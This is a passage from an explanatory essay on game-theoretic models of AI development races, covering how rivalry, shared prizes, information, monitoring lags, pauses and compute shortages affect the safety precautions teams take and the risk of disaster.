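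Each new team in Gan's model brings its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the teams. They find that with more teams, less of the pool goes to safety and more to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

In the invented race used earlier to illustrate their model, two teams race for 2.9 years on average, with a 12.0 percent risk of disaster. Dividing the same resources among four teams shortens the race to 2.5 years and raises the risk to 15.9 percent. Adding two teams with their own resources to the original two raises the risk by almost the same amount but shortens the race to 1.3 years, because total resources double.

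The same distinction applies when teams leave during a delay. The race slows a little if four teams merge into two and pool their chips, but it slows much more if two teams close and nobody else gets their chips.

A new team can also make the race safer if it has different aims. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, the model suggests a government project that prioritized safety over speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more cautious.

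### What enmity measures

Enmity compares how much a team loses when a rival wins safely with how much it loses in a disaster:

e = (value of own safe win − value of rival's safe win) / (value of own safe win − value of disaster).

If these outcomes are worth 100, 40 and 0 to a team, its enmity is (100 − 40)/100 = 0.6. The 60-point difference can include lost profits, lost power and fear of what the rival would do with the AI.

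Waiting does not by itself change this ratio. If all three outcomes come a year later, discounting reduces their values by the same factor, which cancels. A delay lowers enmity if and only if something that happens during it shrinks the gap in value between winning and losing safely, relative to the gap between winning and a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Enmity would also fall if teams came to see a disaster as worse. If the value of a disaster in the example fell from 0 to −100, enmity would fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

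Sharing discoveries can also narrow the capability gap. If it halved both the gap and enmity, the top team's safety, Δ/e, would stay the same. Complete and immediate sharing works better in Gan's model, lowering the hurdle from 8.3 to 0.25 percent a month, because no team can get ahead and each counts all the danger its research adds. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research private, so teams would still have a reason to race.

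### When enmity almost disappears

As enmity approaches zero, the risk in the precipice model disappears if teams know nothing or everything about their capabilities. It does not disappear if they know only their own. Safety then approaches x, the team's height above the bottom of the capability range, up to a maximum of 1. With a range of 1, the risk falls only to 33 percent for two teams and 17 percent for five. (At enmities below about 0.09, the formulas make five teams safer than two at every capability range.)

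This happens because very weak teams have almost no chance of winning with full precautions, so they risk almost nothing by cutting them. Even a slight preference for winning makes them do so. Slightly stronger teams must then cut theirs to stay ahead, and so on up to the strongest teams. A strong team that refused would let a weaker, less careful team win. At an enmity of exactly zero, no team has a reason to start cutting, and full safety is an equilibrium.

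Gan's model has a similar limit. Cutting the prize for market leadership to a third lowers the probability of disaster from 75 to 49 percent, because a team gives up less by losing. If finishing early had no effect on who won the prize, the probability would fall to 12 percent. That is still twice the 6 percent under the best common rule, since each of the three teams ignores two thirds of the danger it creates.

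### Sharing the prize

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models one way to reduce enmity. Before the race ends, every team promises to donate a share, τ (tau), of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. A second quantity, d, measures how the teams value those donations. It is 0 if a team values them as much as keeping the money and 1 if it considers them as bad as a disaster. The promise changes enmity to

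e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If d is 1, the fraction equals 1 and the promise has no effect. A smaller prize makes winning less attractive but also leaves less for a disaster to destroy, so shrinking the prize is not enough. Enmity falls only if the losers get something they value from the donations.

Suppose again that the gap is 0.25 and enmity is 0.5, so the top team's safety is 0.5. If d is 0.4, promising half the prize lowers enmity to about 0.31 and raises safety to 0.8. Promising 62.5 percent lowers enmity to 0.25 and achieves full safety. The top team's expected payoff then rises from 0.5 to 0.75 despite the donation, and the second team's rises from 0.25 to 0.56. Both would therefore sign during a delay even if they already knew who was ahead.

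Teams that do not yet know their capabilities are more willing to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous. With two teams, a capability range of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, they gain from promising the whole prize if d is no more than about 0.4. With five teams, the limit is about 0.67. These results assume that the clause takes effect only if everyone signs and that the winner keeps its promise. According to the paper, a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

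Prize-sharing also weakens the race in Tan's model. If the second player receives a share S of the prize, going first is better only when the AI is worth more than I/((1 − 2S)q), where I is the cost of deployment and q is the chance that the AI is safe. In the earlier example, with a cost of 10 and a 50 percent chance of safety, giving the second player a quarter of the prize raises this threshold from 20 to 40. The share would have to be about 45 percent to eliminate the suicide region, in which players deploy despite expecting a loss.

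### When milder rivalry makes restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh's model can give the opposite result. Its closest equivalent to enmity is β, which measures how much a rival's progress reduces a team's profit. Pacing is an equilibrium under a constant hazard only when that hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where α is the effect of a team's own progress on its profit and g is the speed of safety research. Lowering β raises this cutoff.

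With α at 2 and g at 0.5, reducing β from 1 to 0.5 raises the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75 a year. At a hazard of 0.6, the teams could pace before the change but not after it. When teams hurt each other less, their profits grow faster if they all race, so they give up more by slowing down. The condition for racing to be an equilibrium does not depend on β, so racing remains possible in both cases.

This β measures the profit lost while both teams are still developing AI, whereas enmity in the precipice model measures how bad it is for a team to lose the race. If the teams agreed to share the final prize, enmity would fall, but β might not change. An agreement that protected each team's current customers from its rival would lower β and could remove the teams' reason to hold back.

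## When the delay changes what teams know about each other

A delay gives teams time to learn how capable they are and where their rivals stand. Published research, leaks and spying can continue while nobody can train a new system. In the racing-to-the-precipice model, this learning usually makes the race more dangerous, but later models show when it makes the race safer.

### Why ignorance can be safer

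For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 2, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it cut its precautions slightly, the harm from the added risk would cancel the benefit of a better chance of winning, so it has no reason to cut them.

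A weak team that learns its capability is 0.5 knows it will win only a quarter of the time, so extra risk lowers its expected payoff only slightly, and it chooses a safety level of 0.25. Stronger teams then have to cut their own precautions to stay ahead, and every team ends up with a safety level of half its capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3.

When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend only on the gap between them. The leader takes full precautions if it is at least 1 ahead, which happens in a quarter of races. In the other three quarters, the second team is close enough that the leader cuts its precautions, and the risk averages 56 percent.

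An otherwise neutral freeze could therefore raise the risk from zero to 33 or 42 percent by giving these teams time to learn. But for some other values, the same formulas give a higher risk when information is not public.

| Enmity | Capability range | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if they know their own capability | Risk if they know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
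| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Armstrong and colleagues explain why secrecy is safer when the range of possible capabilities is wide. With private information, the race is dangerous only if both teams are weak, and doubling a wide range cuts the chance of that to a quarter. With public information, the race is dangerous if the teams are close in capability, and doubling the range only halves that chance.

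If the range, μ, is at least 1 + e, the formulas make public information riskier than private information when

μ > [(e + 1)² + e²]/(3e).

At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer only if the range is below about 1.67. At a range of 2, it is safer only if enmity is below about 0.29. Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with a cube in place of the first square, which would contradict the 33 and 42 percent above.

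In the fourth row of the table, the effect of a delay depends on what teams learn first. If each team learned only its own strength during the delay, the risk would rise from zero to 56 percent. If the teams then learned each other's strength, the risk would fall to 42 percent.

### How luck changes the ranking

Emery-Xu and colleagues are more favourable to openness. In their model, public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead in score almost settles who wins. With a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier only when their decisiveness parameter exceeds 6. At that value, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65 percent of the time, whereas in the precipice model it always wins.

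Luck helps most where public information is most dangerous, which is when the teams are level. Suppose two level teams both choose a safety level of s, and decisiveness is m. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each extra win is worth es. The cut costs it ε/2. The two sides balance when

s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1.

Emery-Xu and colleagues do not state this formula, but it follows from the equations in their paper. Without luck, level teams take no precautions. When luck plays a part and enmity is 0.9, they choose a safety level of 0.37 if decisiveness is 6 and full safety if it is 2.

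Luck has less effect when teams know only their own capability. The danger then comes from teams that believe they are weak. Because the gap between winner and loser is typically large, a little luck rarely changes the result, and teams adjust their precautions more slowly.

The disagreement thus comes mainly from the assumption that the highest score always wins, and partly from the choice of numbers. At a range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the precipice formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent for both public and private information, so secrecy has no advantage at those values even when the highest score always wins. At a range of 4 and an enmity of 1, the same formulas give a risk 15 percentage points lower under secrecy. In both papers, teams are at least as safe knowing nothing as knowing only their own capability.

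Whether a delay that reveals rivals' positions helps may therefore depend on when it happens. Early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, a team that learns it is far ahead has room to be careful. A team that learns it is level with its rivals gains little by skimping on safety at that stage, but gains a lot by doing so near the end.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed him. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They illustrate the opposite danger with Sputnik, which showed the United States that the race was close and prompted it to launch its own satellite within four months. Both cases show governments speeding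 up because of what they believed about a rival, but they give little evidence about precautions, the behavior the model predicts.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recommends transparency as a way to reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour. But its players tended to copy an opponent's UNSAFE move, which suggests that seeing a rival act recklessly can also make others reckless. The experiment did not vary what players knew, so it cannot show whether transparency would reduce unsafe behaviour or spread it.

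### Where teams stop when they can see each other

Information also affects whether teams can stop. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) models two teams that advance at full speed until each decides to stop for good. The hazard depends on the leading team's technology and ends once both teams stop, but each team keeps earning profits from what it has built.

One more step of progress raises a team's later profits by some proportion but risks losing all of them. A team whose rival has already stopped will continue as long as the proportional gain exceeds the risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the teams see each other's decisions immediately, the frontier never passes the point where the gain equals the risk for two tied teams.

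The proof works backwards. If both teams reach that level and one stops, the other sees it and no longer has any reason to continue, so it stops too. Each team therefore knows that it can end the danger by stopping first. Continuing would expose it to more hazard than the extra profit is worth.

For example, suppose a team's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at 25 percent a year. The hazard starts at 10 percent a year and doubles with each year's worth of progress. These hazard figures are invented. The hazard reaches 50 percent after 2.3 years of progress, and both teams stop there. The chance of a disaster before they stop is 44 percent.

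Both teams would prefer to stop earlier. When they advance together, their profits grow at only 25 percent a year, so they would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 25 percent, after 1.3 years. The chance of disaster would then be 19 percent. Neither team stops at that point, because its rival would continue without it.

A freeze does not move the stopping point, because the condition depends on the level of technology, not the date. Two teams that would have stopped after 2.3 years of progress still stop there, but later. A slowdown does not move it either. At half speed, a month of work brings half the gain in profit and half the danger, so the two are still equal at the same level of technology. Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss these delays, but both results follow from their stopping rule.

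Safety research during the delay would lead teams to go further before stopping. If it halved the hazard at every level, the teams in the example would make another year's worth of progress, stopping when the hazard was again 50 percent. The chance of disaster would rise from 44 to 48 percent, because the extra progress would add more risk than the research removed.

Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a version in which the danger continues after the teams stop. The rate at which the hazard rises then deters them from continuing. A high but constant hazard would not deter them, since they would face it whether or not they stopped.

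### Slow news and low trust

The backward reasoning fails if a team cannot quickly see that its rival has stopped. A team that stops first then falls behind, and the danger continues because the rival keeps racing until it finds out. If teams find out slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is eventually certain.

Fudenberg and Koh calculate how slow the news has to be when the hazard is constant and high enough that both teams would gain by stopping. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average detection delay exceeds

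(λ − α + β)/(rα),

where λ is the hazard, r is the discount rate, and α and β measure how strongly a team's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. With the values in their charts, and time measured in years, the limit is 15 years, so no realistic delay would matter. But with an α of 2, a β of 1 and a discount rate of 3, as in their September paper, and a hazard of 2.5, the limit is only three months. Impatient teams care less about the safe profits they would earn after both had stopped.

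With faster news, every equilibrium eventually ends in a stop. Each team would like the other to stop first, so both wait and go past the level where they would have stopped if they could observe each other perfectly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

A slowdown reduces this overshoot because teams make less progress while they wait for news. At half speed, the same detection delay allows at most about half as much overshoot. However, the slowdown does not change the limit in the formula above, because it scales λ, α and β by the same factor, which cancels. Teams that could race forever at full speed could therefore also do so at half speed.

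A freeze instead gives teams a brief opportunity to stop for good. If news of a stop takes six months on average to reach a rival, racing forever is an equilibrium for the impatient teams above. But if one team stops for good at the start of a surprise 12-month freeze, its rival has an 86 percent chance of finding out before research resumes, which makes stopping better than racing forever. By the same calculation, a freeze of about six weeks would be enough. However, every team looks as if it has stopped during a freeze, so a team would have to show that it had stopped for good by doing something visibly permanent, such as dismantling its training programme.

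Trust creates a separate problem. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each team might be facing a rival that will never stop, whatever it sees. With the values in their charts and an average detection delay of two years, there are three possibilities:

- If a team thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, two willing teams may stop at once or race forever.
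- Above about 17 percent, racing forever becomes steadily less likely as trust rises.

These levels of trust are very low, but they depend heavily on how patient the teams are. For the more impatient teams and an average delay of one month, the same formulas imply that a race to disaster is unavoidable when trust is below about 59 percent.

When trust is low, better monitoring can keep teams from stopping. If both teams plan to stop on the same date, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster news strengthens that temptation by shortening the wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with about an 8 percent chance that a rival is willing to stop, teams can stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive. They cannot stop at all if it takes between 7 and 28 months. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes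 worthwhile.

A chip shortage does little to build this kind of trust because, unlike a voluntary pause, it gives no evidence of whether a team would be willing to pause if it had more chips.

All these results assume that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if teams could start again, the threat of resuming could keep them all stopped at an earlier point, or it could keep them racing past the level where they would otherwise stop.

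### Models that rivals have not seen

In the September paper by Fudenberg and Koh, teams that can see each other's progress may either race or pace themselves when risk is intermediate. The paper then adds a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it. Rivals see only released models, and only those earn profits or create danger.

A lag of length L lets a team cheat by racing in secret for that long while its rival keeps pacing at speed g. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the cheater is L × (1 − g) ahead, and it keeps that lead. With a g of 0.5, a six-month lag gives the cheater a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

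Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never gets too high, teams at intermediate risk can keep pacing only when the lag is short enough. At low risk they can't keep pacing however short the lag is, while at high risk they can with any lag. Racing remains an equilibrium in every case.

The table applies their condition to a constant hazard, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. The last column shows the result if capability and safety research both slow to 80 percent of their old speed.

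| Hazard per year | Longest lag that allows pacing | Longest lag after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.1 months | 3.1 months |
| 0.75 | 3.2 months | 9.2 months |
| 0.9 | 7.3 months | Any |

Part of the improvement comes from the smaller hidden lead, since a team working at 80 percent speed gets only 80 percent as far ahead before its rival notices. At a hazard of 0.75, this alone would raise the limit from 3.2 to 4 months. The rest comes from the extra danger a slower racer faces for each gain in capability, which gives teams less reason to cheat.

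That second benefit disappears if the danger comes from training new systems rather than from running them. Each step would then be as dangerous as before, but the teams would discount later steps more heavily. The limit at a hazard of 0.75 would be 3.1 months, almost the same as without the slowdown.

A freeze has no such lasting effect, because when it ends, teams return to their old speed and the same lag hides the same amount of progress. Its one advantage is a temporary one, that everything companies had hidden becomes public before research restarts if the freeze is longer than the lag and they keep releasing finished models.

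A chip shortage could also make the lag longer, because a company may lack the computing power to offer a new system to customers. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by having outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, work inside the companies and track their unreleased systems. This would also help with a risk the formal model leaves out, which is that a system can be dangerous before its release.

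### The time left to answer a secret advance

A hidden lead is especially serious for an agreement between countries. Suppose the leading country and the follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* have both promised to pause. If the follower secretly resumes research, the leader has to discover this and restart its own research before the follower overtakes it. Gan calls the time the leader has to do this the response window.

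The window shrinks even if both countries keep their promise, because the chips that pile up during the pause steadily shorten the follower's catch-up time from its original 12 months.

Gan then asks how long the window has to be. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before subtracting the cost of monitoring, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2. A country caught in time ends up in the open race, so cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent.

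A shorter window requires more monitoring to achieve that 32 percent. Each country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, the amount it gains from restraint. At the cost Gan assumes, this is enough only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer accept the cost of the agreement.

The agreement's end date is sensitive to the inputs. The agreement would last only until month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its research, or if compute doubled every three months instead of every six. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost would prevent it from starting.

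Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The calculation also assumes that overtaking the leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still finishes first.

### If a shortage stops compute growth

Gan does not consider a shortage, but the paper's equations can be used to calculate its effect. If compute stopped growing at the start of the pause, a secret programme would be no faster for starting later, and it would gain no new chips while it ran. The follower would need about 15 months to catch up whenever it began. That is more than twice the 6.9 months required, so the shrinking window would no longer end the agreement.

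A temporary shortage would postpone the end of the agreement by as long as the shortage lasted. Six months without compute growth at the start would move the end from month 18.9 to month 24.9. The later a lasting shortage began, the shorter the window would be, because the countries would already have more chips. The window would stay at about 10.4 months if growth stopped after a year, but it would already be too short if growth stopped after about month 23.

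The shortage would have to limit secret programmes as well as declared ones. A country with a hidden stock of chips or its own supply could still become faster while its rival believed that progress had stopped.

A shortage would also do little for countries that are nearly equal. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and did all its own research, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months at the start of Gan's pause. Without compute growth, it would need about 5.1 months. That is still less than 6.9 months, so the agreement could not begin unless monitoring became cheaper.
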